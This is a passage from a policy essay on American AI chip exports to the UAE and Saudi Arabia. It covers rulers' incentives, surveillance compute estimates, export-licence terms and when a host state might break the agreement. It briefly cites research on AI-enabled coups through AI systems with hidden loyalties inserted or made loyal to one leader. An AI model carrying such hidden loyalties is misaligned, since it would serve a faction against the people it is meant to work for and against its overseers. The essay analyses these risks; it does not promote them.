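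The people who maintain the AI would gain some of the power the guards lost. A ruler with an automated army would depend on a few engineers and probably on foreign suppliers. He could treat the engineers very well and watch them closely, which is easier with fifty people than with fifty thousand, but each engineer could do more damage than a single guard could.

Relatives are the group a hereditary ruler would find hardest to replace with AI, because his claim to the throne comes from the family. During the struggle that removed King Saud in 1964, his half-brother Faisal had the National Guard surround Saud's palace. If the guards had been machines that only Saud controlled, the family might have failed to remove him, whereas Faisal might have succeeded sooner if he had controlled them.

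*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three dangers: AI systems built to be loyal to one leader, hidden loyalties that somebody inserts into a system, and exclusive access to the strongest models. Any of the three could help a ruler stay in power, but the second and third could also help a relative replace him.

Saudi Arabia has already concentrated power without much help from AI. In 2017 Mohammed bin Salman became crown prince, the king removed the crown prince's cousin and possible rival as head of the National Guard, and the authorities detained hundreds of princes, officials and businessmen in a Riyadh hotel. The crown prince is 41 and his father, the king, is 90. If he inherits the throne, he could rule for forty years, far longer than any export agreement is likely to last.

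Abu Dhabi's crown prince and the head of its AI company, G42, are different people. In March 2023 the president, Mohamed bin Zayed, made his son Khaled crown prince and appointed two of his own brothers, Hazza and Tahnoun, as deputy rulers. If Khaled succeeds his father, his uncle Tahnoun may still control G42. There is no public evidence of a quarrel between them, but the arrangement makes it hard to predict who will control the data centres in twenty years. Critics who worry that a ruler's successor might break today's promises should also consider that the successor may not fully control the company that made them.

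An absolute ruler is accountable to almost no one, so his need for soldiers and officials is one of the few checks on his power. If AI replaced them, hardly any check would remain. In a democracy, replacing them would also remove a check on the government, but elections, courts and the press would still work. Those can fail too, and Amodei warns that AI tools might let a democratic government evade them, because so few people are needed to operate the tools.

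### How little compute a police state needs

Monitoring a population takes far less compute than the Gulf states plan to install. Suppose a government wanted a language model to read 10,000 words a day for every resident, which would cover most people's messages and a good many phone calls. That is about 13,000 tokens each. A chip that handles 1,000 tokens a second and is busy half the time gets through 43 million a day. The number of chips is then:

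chips = residents × 13,000 ÷ 43 million

This comes to about 3,300 chips drawing roughly 6 MW for the UAE's 11 million residents, and about 10,600 chips drawing 21 MW for Saudi Arabia's 35 million. A model that ran ten times slower would need ten times as many chips, though models usually process text faster than they generate it. Even the slower model would need only about 65 MW in the UAE, far less than the capacity Khazna already has in operation.

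These numbers are small compared with a gigawatt campus, and the Emirati armed forces can now receive American chips without a licence. Refusing to approve the campus would therefore do very little to protect people in the UAE from surveillance. The same is true in Saudi Arabia, where Humain's first delivery of 6,000 chips would cover more than half the country at the faster rate. The Gulf's share of world compute is only weakly linked to its rulers' power at home, because domestic surveillance needs only a tiny share.

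Amodei imagines a government using AI to find pockets of disloyalty and stamp them out before they grow. The government would also need access to people's messages, but the Emirati and Saudi governments both have considerable power over local telecoms companies, and Abu Dhabi has run an emirate-wide surveillance system called Falcon Eye since 2016. Saudi Arabia already punishes speech that reaches very few people. In 2023 a court sentenced Mohammed al-Ghamdi, a retired teacher, to death for posts and videos, although his two anonymous accounts had ten followers between them, according to Human Rights Watch. After an appeal, the sentence became 30 years in prison.

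AI would let the government monitor more people. But a system that wrongly flagged one in a thousand UAE residents each day would produce 11,000 false alarms a day, and police would have to check them or arrest people at random. The government would need fewer informers but more investigators, at least until it trusted AI to investigate.

### Wars and hacking before the data centres

Both states have used force abroad without much help from AI. In March 2015, a Saudi-led coalition that included the UAE intervened in Yemen's civil war. UN-appointed experts later reported that both coalition members and their Houthi opponents may have committed war crimes. In October 2021, the UN Human Rights Council voted not to renew the experts' mandate, ending that source of outside scrutiny.

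UN experts found in 2019 that the UAE, Jordan and Turkey had routinely broken the arms embargo on Libya. The UAE supported the commander Khalifa Haftar, whose campaign relied partly on Chinese-made drones. The UAE said it respected UN resolutions.

The most serious accusations concern Sudan, where the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, have fought the army since April 2023. In January 2024 a UN panel of experts said there were "credible" allegations that the UAE was sending the RSF weapons through an airport in eastern Chad. The UAE denied this and said its flights carried humanitarian aid, including supplies for a field hospital. A year later the US government concluded that the RSF had committed genocide, and it imposed sanctions on the group's leader and on seven RSF-owned companies based in the UAE.

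Sudan took the UAE to the International Court of Justice in March 2025, accusing it of complicity in genocide. The court dismissed the case on 5 May for lack of jurisdiction, because the UAE had made a reservation when it joined the Genocide Convention. The judges did not decide whether the UAE had armed the RSF or been complicit in genocide.

In Libya and Yemen the UAE relied largely on aircraft, money and local fighters, which suits a rich country with few citizens. AI fits this approach well because it could let fewer Emirati officers analyse drone footage, plan supply flights and help partners choose targets. State-owned EDGE, the country's main arms company, announced a joint venture with the American firm Anduril in November 2025 to make autonomous systems. A data centre would help with planning and design, but the state would still need factories, fuel and people on the ground.

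Phillips-Robins and colleagues add that a country with its own compute can keep running military AI in a crisis, when a foreign provider might restrict access. For the UAE, this applies only to models it holds itself, not to a service that OpenAI could switch off.

Cyber operations are a more direct use of frontier AI, because they depend more on computers, a capable model and good access than on soldiers. In 2021 three former American intelligence operatives who had worked for an Emirati company agreed to pay nearly $1.7 million to settle US charges over hacking. In 2017 someone hacked Qatar's state news agency and published false quotations from the country's emir. The Washington Post reported that American intelligence officials believed the UAE was behind it, which the UAE denied. Saudi Arabia recruited people inside Twitter to get information on the government's critics, and an American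 jury convicted one of them in 2022.

A shortage of skilled people partly limited those operations. A few thousand AI agents that could find and exploit software flaws would change that. Amodei argues that only comparably powerful AI could defend against such attacks. The United States and Israel would have it, and Iran might get help from China. Sudan, Yemen and private dissidents would be much more exposed. So a Gulf ruler would probably gain power over people who are already weak, and a Gulf bid for world domination, the extreme version of the third premise, remains far-fetched.

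The two states should not count as one power either. In late December 2025 Saudi Arabia bombed a shipment at the Yemeni port of Mukalla, saying it had come from the UAE and was meant for southern separatists. The UAE denied that the shipment contained weapons and said it would withdraw its remaining forces from Yemen. The two countries' combined gigawatts are a fair measure of the region's capacity, but not of what either ruler could do.

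Weak accountability could make military AI more dangerous in another way. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that regimes which suppress dissent and punish people who report bad news are more likely to suffer disasters with powerful AI, and compare this to Chernobyl. The ruler might be the last to hear that a targeting system was making mistakes. Democracies also conceal military errors, but a newspaper or a parliamentary committee has some chance of discovering them.

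### Serving half the world

In May 2026 the UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, said that the Abu Dhabi campus could "serve roughly half the world's population", Khaleej Times reported. The claim is mostly about the campus's distance from users. In *PetroCompute*, an essay on Gulf computing, Alzabin estimates that data centres in the region could reach four billion internet users within 100 milliseconds, fast enough for an answer to seem immediate.

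If each chip produced 1,000 tokens a second and were in use half the time, the full 5 GW campus could supply each of four billion people with about 26,000 tokens a day, which is plenty for a chatbot. With the slower model, each person would get 2,600, enough for a few short answers. At the faster rate, the first 200 MW would produce about 1,100 per person. None of these amounts would be enough to run a personal AI agent all day for everyone, so at most a small minority of the four billion could depend on the campus for serious work.

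People within range of Gulf data centres may not become customers. India, for example, is well within range but has data centres of its own. A Middle East Institute report on Gulf AI infrastructure suggests a more realistic group of customers in Iraq, Jordan, Egypt and perhaps Pakistan, which would use Gulf computing to speed up their own digital services. The report also recommends that the Gulf sell compute to countries that cannot build enough themselves, as a way to keep them on American technology instead of Chinese.

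Abu Dhabi could offer these countries cheap or free computing as aid, reserve capacity for a friendly government when chips were scarce, or pay for a model in the local language. It could later refuse to renew the offer. Most of this would not require taking any machines offline. A government whose finance ministry had moved its tax records and software to G42's cloud would hesitate to vote against the UAE at the United Nations.

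The power to refuse service depends on who controls the provider. An Emirati official could not cut Kenya off from ChatGPT on his own, because OpenAI and Microsoft choose their own customers, subject to American law. He might ask them to, and a company waiting for a permit might agree. He would have more influence over Core42, which the ruling family controls.

Hosting could also give Abu Dhabi access to its clients' information. A client government would have to trust that nobody was reading its files, and a past case gives reason for doubt. In 2019 the New York Times reported that American officials regarded ToTok, a popular Emirati messaging app, as a spying tool. Company records later linked the app to G42. ToTok's founders denied the spying accusation. Encryption can protect stored files fairly well, but a model usually has to process a question in readable form. Some chips can shield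 data even then, but the customer has to trust the chip and how the operator set it up.

Both states already have other ways to influence poorer countries. An Abu Dhabi fund agreed in February 2024 to invest $35 billion in Egypt during a currency crisis. In December 2019 Pakistan's prime minister pulled out of a summit in Kuala Lumpur that Saudi Arabia disliked. Turkey's president said Saudi Arabia had threatened to withdraw its deposits from Pakistan's central bank and send Pakistani workers home, but the Saudi embassy denied this. Access to an AI service is still a minor favour compared with deposits and jobs, though it could become a larger one if governments came to depend on the service.

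Cutting off a neighbour does not always make it comply. In June 2017 Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Bahrain and Egypt closed their borders, ports and airspace to Qatar and issued thirteen demands, including the closure of the broadcaster Al Jazeera. Qatar found new suppliers through Oman, Turkey and Iran, and had plenty of money to pay them. The four states ended the boycott in January 2021 without getting their demands met. A poor country cut off from its computing supply would have fewer options than Qatar had, but every other client would see that the same could happen to them.

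### Growth after oil and the value of trust

Both governments say they are building for economic reasons. The Middle East Institute report describes a wish to diversify Gulf economies and to make the region a critical and trusted part of the world's AI system. In a speech in Washington, the UAE's ambassador, Al Otaiba, said that his country was "all in on American tech" and was not hedging, and that the future of AI would belong to countries willing to be held accountable. Such a speech is weak evidence of private intentions, weaker than the money his government has committed.

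Gulf rulers have a real economic motive to build data centres. Alzabin notes that Gulf producers can pump oil for less than $10 a barrel, compared with more than $50 for American shale. They may therefore end up with a growing share of a shrinking market, which would leave them more exposed to the oil price. Selling compute would give them another way to earn money from the same energy. Alzabin also warns that they may earn less from it than they hope. When the iPhone launched in 2007, the phone network AT&T was worth more than twice as much as Apple. By the time Alzabin wrote the essay, Apple was worth about twenty times as much as AT&T.

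On this view, a ruler who wanted the income would protect his reputation as a host. Seizing one customer's machines would frighten the others and make the rest of the campus hard to rent. This is a good argument against seizing machines or reading clients' files, at least while foreign customers bring in a meaningful part of the state's income. The argument weakens if most of the capacity goes to the ruler's own ministries and companies, because he has no need to reassure them.

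Commercial pressure has little force at home or in distant wars. The state's reading of its residents' messages gives OpenAI's customers no commercial reason to leave Abu Dhabi, and what happened in Sudan does not seem to have put American companies off either. Alzabin records that Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, three months after the UN panel's report on Sudan. The US and UAE presidents unveiled the 5 GW campus ten days after the International Court of Justice dismissed Sudan's case against the UAE. Investors were reassured about chips, China and cybersecurity, the subjects on which the UAE had promised to change.

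## The conditions attached to US chip exports

Most of the promises the UAE and Saudi Arabia have made to Washington in return for chips are about China. American officials feared that Gulf buyers would pass the chips on to Chinese companies or rent them out to Chinese users, so they wrote their rules to prevent this. They wrote very little about what a Gulf ruler may do with the chips himself, the subject of premise 5.

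### From a near-ban to licence-free sales

In late 2023 the Biden administration effectively barred shipments of Nvidia's best chips to the UAE and Saudi Arabia because of their deep ties with Chinese technology firms, according to *Trump's AI thaw*, an analysis by the European think tank ECFR. The ban delayed several flagship projects, and Chinese companies responded by offering AI platforms with few or no limits on their use.

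The following year the administration offered data centres a way to regain access to US chips, according to Silicon UK's *US Moves To Facilitate AI Chip Shipments To Middle East*. A data centre that became a "Validated End User" could receive chips under one general authorisation. In return it had to disclose its current and potential customers, file reports and let American officials inspect the site. The scheme limited quantities, and the host government might also have to give assurances. That year G42 agreed to use American technology instead of Chinese as part of its deal with Microsoft.

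In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration added the AI Diffusion Rule, which strictly limited chip exports to most of the world, including the UAE. On 13 May 2025, two days before the ceremony in Abu Dhabi, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* notes that the new agreement promised G42 far more computing power than the rule would have allowed.

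The reported figure of 500,000 chips a year comes from that May 2025 framework. *Renewed Indications of U.S.-Gulf AI Alignment*, from the Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington, describes the framework as a preliminary agreement, with imports to begin in 2025. Neither government has published the text, so both the figure and G42's one-fifth share come from press reports.

The framework also includes a "matching investment provision", according to Particle.news' *U.S. Partners with Gulf States on AI Infrastructure, Reversing Export Restrictions*, a machine-written digest. The White House said at the time that the UAE would invest in, build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as its own. Taken literally, matching a 5 GW campus would cost about $190 billion at Epoch AI's price for Stargate UAE. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department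 Authorization* (Al Otaiba, 2025) lists American data centres among the UAE's investments but does not show that they match those in the UAE.

The chips came slowly. The first licences, in October 2025, covered only American customers in the UAE. On 19 November the Commerce Department announced in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* that G42 and Humain could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips. That was about a third of G42's annual share under the draft framework. Observer's *U.S. Approves Advanced Chip Sales to Middle East A.I. Giants* (2025) put the deals' estimated value at $1 billion.

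The department's statement does not explain how to count "equivalent" chips, which could matter to Humain. Its October 2026 order covers about 6,000 Blackwell chips and 21,000 of the more powerful Vera Rubin chips. If each Vera Rubin chip counts as 1.4 Blackwells or more, the order would use up the whole allowance, unless Washington has raised it since.

The UAE had received its first batch of advanced chips by May 2026, according to its ambassador. Since 10 July, approved recipients in the UAE have been able to import such chips without a licence under a rule published in the Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). The approved recipients include Emirati government agencies, G42, Core42 and eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. MGX, the Abu Dhabi fund, is not on the list, but the Bureau of Industry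 and Security (BIS) said that it intended to "favorably review" licence applications involving the fund.

The July rule sets no limit on quantity, so the 500,000 figure no longer restricts anyone under published law, whatever the terms of the secret framework. Saudi Arabia received no comparable treatment, and Humain still needs licences.

### How a licence works

The exporter, not the buyer, applies for the licence. Nvidia, or a company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips, tells the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) who will receive the goods, where they will go and how they will be used. BIS consults the departments of State, Defense and Energy, and an unresolved disagreement can go up to the president. Licences normally last four years, but BIS can change, suspend or revoke one without notice.

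US officials can attach almost any condition to chip exports. A rule on sales to China, published in January (Federal Register, 2026), shows how specific the conditions can be. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what its maker ships to customers in the United States. The buyer must screen its own customers, and an independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves. The Commerce Department has not published the "rigorous security and reporting requirements" it imposed on G42 and Humain. The Middle East Institute has urged it to do so, so that companies know what standard to build to.

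For the UAE, the July rule replaces case-by-case licensing with a list. To join, a company asks BIS for an advisory opinion. The commerce secretary then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The Defense Department, which has a say in ordinary licences, has no stated role.

BIS did not have to consult the public before issuing the July rule, because American law exempts export-control rules from the usual notice-and-comment process. A later administration could cancel the rule just as quickly, which would stop new shipments but not recover chips already delivered.

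The penalties for breaking export law are severe on paper. A deliberate violation can bring 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Civil fines can reach twice the value of the transaction, so an illegal sale worth $1 billion could cost the seller $2 billion. BIS can also bar a company from receiving American goods by putting it on the Entity List, a public blacklist.

All of this deters companies with staff and bank accounts in America, but it works much less well against a state. A serving head of state is immune from prosecution in American courts, and fining Nvidia would not make an army return a data centre it had seized.

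### The law at the end of 2026

The July rule widens the exceptions to licensing for the UAE but leaves the underlying export controls in place, as a commentary in the National Law Review stresses. Anyone not on the approved list still needs a licence. Approved recipients also remain subject to the general rules on end use, which cover matters such as nuclear and chemical weapons and sales to blacklisted companies.

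A later rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, tightened the controls. It keeps the UAE's licence requirement and list of exceptions, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). It mainly targets Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China or certain other restricted countries.

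The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or roughly 0.3 per cent of the computing power planned for the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE. Splitting the work between connected sites does not avoid the threshold. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule also covers customers that train or supply models for a restricted company, so the company cannot avoid it by using a middleman. A supplier must ask the data centre how it checks its customers. If the data centre won't answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use.

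Under the November rule, chips already installed in a data centre can also come under a new licence requirement if the data centre starts serving a restricted customer, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators that already have such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days of the rule taking effect or face restrictions on future exports. BIS will decide applications case by case, as Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes, so operators may be able to keep some Chinese customers. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and blacklisting under the rule.

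The same rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule and the Validated End-User scheme for data centres. This removed the scheme's inspections and assurances from the public regulations. It also removed an export control on the weights of the most advanced models, which Washington had never enforced.

| Who promises | Conduct covered | How long | Who inspects | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
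| G42 and Humain, for the November 2025 chips (terms secret) | Security of the chips; reporting to Washington | Unknown | BIS | Specific penalty unknown; BIS can revoke the licence |
| UAE government, in the May 2025 framework (text secret) | Preventing diversion to China | Unknown | BIS has an export control officer in the UAE | Unknown |
| UAE government, in the same framework (official summary and press reports only) | Matching investment in American data centres | No known deadline | Nobody named | None known |
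| G42, in its deals with Microsoft (contracts known only from company statements and press reports) | American technology instead of Chinese; site security, cybersecurity and customer checks | Unknown | Presumably Microsoft | A claim for breach of contract |
| G42 and Core42 (public rule) | Becoming US companies or winning a new approval | By 6 April 2027 | Commerce Department | They need licences for new chips |
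| Chip suppliers and data-centre operators (public rule) | No large-scale computing for Chinese and other restricted companies without a licence | No end date | Suppliers check the data centre; BIS checks suppliers | Fines, prison, loss of future supplies |
| Anyone holding the chips (public law) | No resale or transfer to an unapproved user without a licence | As long as the law stays in force | BIS | Fines, prison, blacklisting |

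The pledge to drop Chinese technology is the UAE's best-known concession on AI. The pledge on record was made by a company, G42, as part of a commercial deal, and it is hard to tell how far G42 has carried it out. In 2025, Commerce Department staff told their superiors that G42 was using equipment and services from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company under American sanctions, according to a Russian summary of POLITICO's reporting (Mail.ru, *Решение Трампа о доступе ОАЭ к передовым технологиям США вызвало серьезную обеспокоенность*). Huawei equipment next to Nvidia's chips would be a much bigger problem than old Huawei equipment in an office network, but it is unclear from the summary which the staff had found.

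### What the public terms leave out

No published condition prohibits either government from using the chips for surveillance, censorship or the pursuit of opponents. The closest is the Commerce Department's July statement, which said the UAE had committed to preventing the "diversion and misuse" of American technology. "Misuse" might cover repression, but no published text defines it, and an Emirati official could reasonably argue that using the chips for policing is normal.

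The public terms loosen restrictions on military use. The July rule approved the Emirati armed forces as a recipient and lifted most of the special restrictions on American goods for Emirati missiles and drones with a range of 300 kilometres or more. BIS wrote that the easier trade would "better equip the UAE defense establishment to support U.S. interests". The rule does not specify what should happen if the same equipment supports Emirati interests that Washington dislikes, for example in Sudan.

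Read literally, the rule would also let the Emirati armed forces take over G42's chips, or even Microsoft's, without an American export licence for the change of user. A transfer of chips inside the UAE needs no licence if every recipient and user is on the approved list, and the armed forces are on it. Probably nobody intended this. The secret conditions on the earlier licences may forbid such a seizure, and the US government would certainly object on other grounds, but it is hard to find a published export condition that a seizure would break.

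There is no cap on the host's share of compute either. The abandoned Diffusion Rule had a similar limit, but it applied to each company. Under the version of the regulations that CustomsMobile reproduces, a company from the United States or a close ally with the broadest authorisation could put no more than 25 per cent of its AI computing power outside that group of countries, and no more than 7 per cent in any single country outside it. Even that rule might have allowed a finished Stargate UAE, which would hold perhaps 6 per cent of OpenAI's AI computing power. The full 5 GW campus would have met the limit only if several companies had shared it.

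Washington issued the licences to companies, so a change of ruler does not affect any of these terms. If Mohammed bin Salman becomes king, for example, Humain's permissions and duties will stay the same. A successor cannot claim that the old ruler's promise has lapsed, but he can inherit control of the chips without making a new one. The public terms do not require Washington to review an approval when power changes hands in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh.

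The clause about G42 becoming an American company comes closest to addressing control. EnterpriseAM, which counts 17 words in the clause, raises as one option a separate US-controlled board for the most sensitive parts of the company. The Wall Street Journal reported a bigger change in a story that Hindustan Times also ran, as *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*. Its unnamed sources said Emirati officials had indicated that American investors would own most of G42. Majority American ownership would limit the ruling family's control more than all the other public terms combined, although the family would still govern the country where the data centres are.

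The deadline may also perversely encourage G42 to order chips early. Its approval lapses on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts, but the approval covers only the receipt of chips, not their use. No public term would make G42 return or switch off chips that arrived before the deadline, though the restrictions on resale and on Chinese customers would still apply to them. The approval sets no limit on quantity, so only Nvidia's supply and the space in Khazna's halls would limit early orders.

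The United States obtained more durable terms from the UAE in their 2009 nuclear cooperation agreement, which runs for thirty years and went before Congress. It forbids the UAE to enrich uranium, gives the United States the right to demand nuclear material back in some circumstances, and binds the state regardless of who rules it. No equivalent agreement on chips has been made public, and the American rules behind the chip arrangements have changed every year since 2023. Apart from the terms on China, the published conditions contain little that a future ruler could break, so premise 5 is largely right on paper, though for a simpler reason than critics usually give.

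### The official case and its opponents

The Commerce Department gave several reasons for the July rule, and most have little to do with AI. The UAE had helped the United States in the war with Iran, had been a "Major Defense Partner" since September 2024, and was America's largest trading partner in the Middle East. The department also praised the UAE's export controls and put Emirati investment in the United States at over $1 trillion. That figure probably includes pledges, since the UAE has promised to invest $1.4 trillion over ten years.

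The war seems to have been decisive. The Journal reports that the UAE carried out dozens of airstrikes on Iran and intercepted hundreds of missiles. After the fighting began, UAE officials went directly to the White House and pointed to India, which had gained better trade terms after becoming a Major Defense Partner in 2016. An American official told the paper that the UAE's choice to fight showed it was a reliable ally. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, replied that being a great partner against Iran did not prove that the UAE could keep a data centre secure.

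The Commerce Department said the November 2025 licences would promote American dominance in AI. The Middle East Institute's explanation is that the United States needs to outbuild China, the Gulf has room to build, and American companies can serve Asia and Africa from there. Gulf countries that use American chips and software are also less likely to switch to Chinese ones, and the American companies would earn money to spend on research. Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy calls the approach a gamble that these gains will outweigh the increased risk of the technology reaching America's adversaries.

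Some critics underestimate the case for selling. Chinese suppliers moved in after the near-ban of 2023, which suggests that refusing to sell would leave the rulers with worse chips and no American conditions. That is a reason to sell chips, but not to keep the terms secret or place so few limits on the buyer. The Emirati government wanted American chips badly enough to lobby two administrations for them, so it would probably have accepted a few more conditions.

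POLITICO's sources say that Commerce Department staff advised in 2025 against easing export controls on the UAE, warning that this could help China get sensitive technology. They described the UAE as the main channel for such leaks in the Middle East. Senior officials, including Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, reportedly set the warnings aside. One former employee said it had felt as though the decision was already made.

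Many of the complaints in Congress have been about money. Four days before Donald Trump's second inauguration, Sheikh Tahnoun and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that the Trump family had recently started. Trump later reported $263 million of income from the sale. At a House hearing in July 2026, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a Democrat, said the chip decision "smells like it could be an illegal pay-to-play scheme". Kessler told her that he had not discussed the UAE's chips with the Trump family or World Liberty's executives, and called the decision one of the administration's most significant achievements. The White House has denied any conflict of interest. CNBC's *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren wanted the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to testify,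 and that MGX had used a World Liberty stablecoin, a digital token tied to the dollar, for its $2 billion investment in the crypto exchange Binance.

Outside government, Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) argue in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* that it is unclear what the United States got for relaxing the rules. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy go further in *How Iran Blew Up Trump's Gulf AI Deals*, writing that the administration gave away all of its leverage. The administration retains some leverage, since G42 faces its April deadline and Saudi Arabia still needs licences, but it has almost none over the Emirati armed forces, because their approval has no expiry date and no limit on quantity.

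Few of these critics object to what the rulers might do with the chips. *Silicon Sandstorms*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, is an exception, and warns that the technology could be used for surveillance, repression or military purposes. The officials and legislators talked mostly about China and the Trump family's business. Both are serious concerns, but even an honest deal that kept every chip away from China would leave Abu Dhabi free to use its share as it liked.

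The main bills in Congress have the same focus. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would help prevent smuggling by enabling exporters to verify where their chips are. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January 2026, would let Congress review and block chip sales to China and other adversaries, much as it can with arms sales. Neither bill in that form would have covered a seizure in Abu Dhabi, because the chips would not move and the UAE is not on the list of adversaries.

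## When either side would stop keeping the agreement

The published conditions barely restrict what a host may do with its own chips, so each side would keep the agreement mostly because it expects to do business with the other later. Premise 5 therefore depends on how much a ruler would have to gain before he gave up that business, and on whether Washington would really take it away from him.

### Promises that stop suiting the people who made them

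A promise is time-inconsistent if it is in someone's interest to make it but will not be in their interest to keep it later. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described this problem in 1977, using patents as one example. A government promises inventors a monopoly so that they will invent. Once the invention exists, the public would be better off if anyone could copy it, so even a government that made the promise sincerely is tempted to break it.

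Raymond Vernon, an economist at Harvard, described a similar pattern in foreign investment in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) and called it the "obsolescing bargain". Before a copper company digs a mine, it can ask for generous terms because the host country wants its money and the company can still go elsewhere. Once the mine is dug, the company cannot move it. By then the copper deposit is proven and local staff have learned the work. The host asks for higher taxes and later for shares, and the company usually agrees because it would rather accept a worse deal than lose the mine.

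Microsoft's data centres in the UAE fit Vernon's description well. Stargate UAE fits it less well, because if G42 owns the chips, much of the sunk investment is Emirati and OpenAI is the party that could leave. Chips also age much faster than mines, so the host has to return to the supplier for new ones every few years, and the supplier regains some bargaining power each time. Stephen Kobrin tested Vernon's idea in 1987 on American manufacturing subsidiaries in developing countries and did not find the built-in decline in bargaining power that companies had suffered in mining and oil. The theory therefore predicts more trouble over the land, halls and power supply than over the chips.

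### What a breach would have to be worth

A host that thinks ahead will comply as long as:

one-off gain from breach < discounted value of future cooperation

"Discounted" means that a benefit counts for less the later it arrives. With a yearly discount factor of 0.9, a benefit of 10 is worth 9 now if it arrives next year and 8.1 if it arrives the year after. If cooperation brings 10 a year and never ends, its value is:

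10 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 10 × 0.9 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 90

A breach worth 60 is unattractive to this host. But if the host expects the benefits of cooperation to stop after three years, they are worth only 9 + 8.1 + 7.3 = 24.4, so the breach is worth more. The host would need to expect at least eleven more years of cooperation to reject the breach.

A real ruler does not know when the cooperation will end, but he can estimate the risk. Suppose he values a benefit next year at 95 per cent of the same benefit this year, and sees a 5 per cent chance each year that the cooperation will collapse for some other reason. His combined discount factor is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, which makes future cooperation worth about 93. If his estimate of the yearly risk rises to 10 per cent, that value falls to 59, and breaking the agreement becomes slightly better for him than keeping it. A modest change in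 American politics could therefore change his decision even if nothing had changed in Abu Dhabi.

The sum also assumes that Washington would certainly and permanently punish a breach. If the ruler expects Washington to relent after a year, he risks losing only 9. If he sees a 50 per cent chance of a permanent cut-off and otherwise no punishment, his expected loss is 45, so he would still gain from a breach worth 60. Doubt about American enforcement therefore gives him more reason to break the agreement, as a short future does.

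Assets in the United States, by contrast, give a ruler a reason to keep the agreement. Abu Dhabi's state funds hold hundreds of billions of dollars in such assets, which a president can freeze, as Jimmy Carter froze Iran's in November 1979. If the ruler with three years left would also lose assets worth 40, his total loss would be 64.4, and he would comply again. He could sell shares quietly before a breach, but data centres would be harder to sell quickly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) says that the UAE has reaffirmed its promise of matching investments in American AI infrastructure. If it keeps that promise, Washington could freeze those investments after a breach.

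In late 2026, either ruler would probably lose more than he gained from a seizure. His foreign tenants would leave at once, and within months free models would be as good as any he took. Besides chips, the UAE would lose the new export status that Abu Dhabi spent years lobbying for. Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* points out that this status covers military goods, satellites and civil nuclear equipment, and that no other Middle Eastern state has it.

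The incentives protect fairly well against a dramatic breach, but badly against a small, quiet one. Letting a blacklisted customer rent some chips through a middleman might be worth only 2 to the ruler, while being caught and permanently cut off would lose him 90. He will still do it if he thinks the chance of that happening is below about 2 per cent.

### What could tip the balance

As AI improves, the ruler would be more tempted to seize the machines only if the value of holding them outright grew faster than the value of being a good customer. Critics mainly worry that AI will become so valuable in war or business that no amount of future trade could compete with seizing it. But the same progress would make cooperation more valuable, because the newest models and chips would also be worth more to a customer. If AI progress doubled both values, the breach would be worth 120 and cooperation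 180, so the ruler would still comply.

The host country could stop keeping the agreement if a cluster and a copy of the weights were enough to improve the model without its makers. It could also do so in a war, when its ruler might want AI for something the supplier refused to do, because cooperation would then be worth very little to him just when he most needed AI.

Hereditary rule probably makes a ruler plan further ahead in normal times. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1993 that an autocrat who expects to rule for long has a reason not to plunder, because plunder would reduce his own future income, and that a king who expects his son to succeed him looks further ahead still. By this reasoning, a Saudi king has more reason to protect his country's reputation with Nvidia than a president who leaves office in four years does.

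A succession crisis would remove the incentive to keep the agreement for the sake of future chips. If two princes are fighting over the throne, the loser gets nothing from chips that arrive in five years, so both will use whatever helps them now. The surveillance systems running in a data centre could help in a palace coup, even if control of the data centre itself might not help much.

A revolution in either country is less likely but would do more damage to the agreement's terms. The shah of Iran bought F-14 fighters, then among the best in the world, and the United States delivered 79 before he fell in 1979. The new government had no interest in American goodwill and kept the aircraft. It lost its supply of American spare parts but still had some F-14s flying more than forty years later.

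An expected cut-off can cause the breach it was meant to punish. A ruler who believes that the next president will stop the chips in early 2029 has about two years of benefits left, worth 17 in the example. He might not seize anything, but he would have good reason to order as many chips as he could and little reason to follow the terms strictly. If American officials saw that coming, they would want to cut him off sooner. Threats therefore work best when the ruler believes that keeping the agreement will keep the chips coming, but Washington has not made that easy to believe.

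### Whether Washington would carry out the threat

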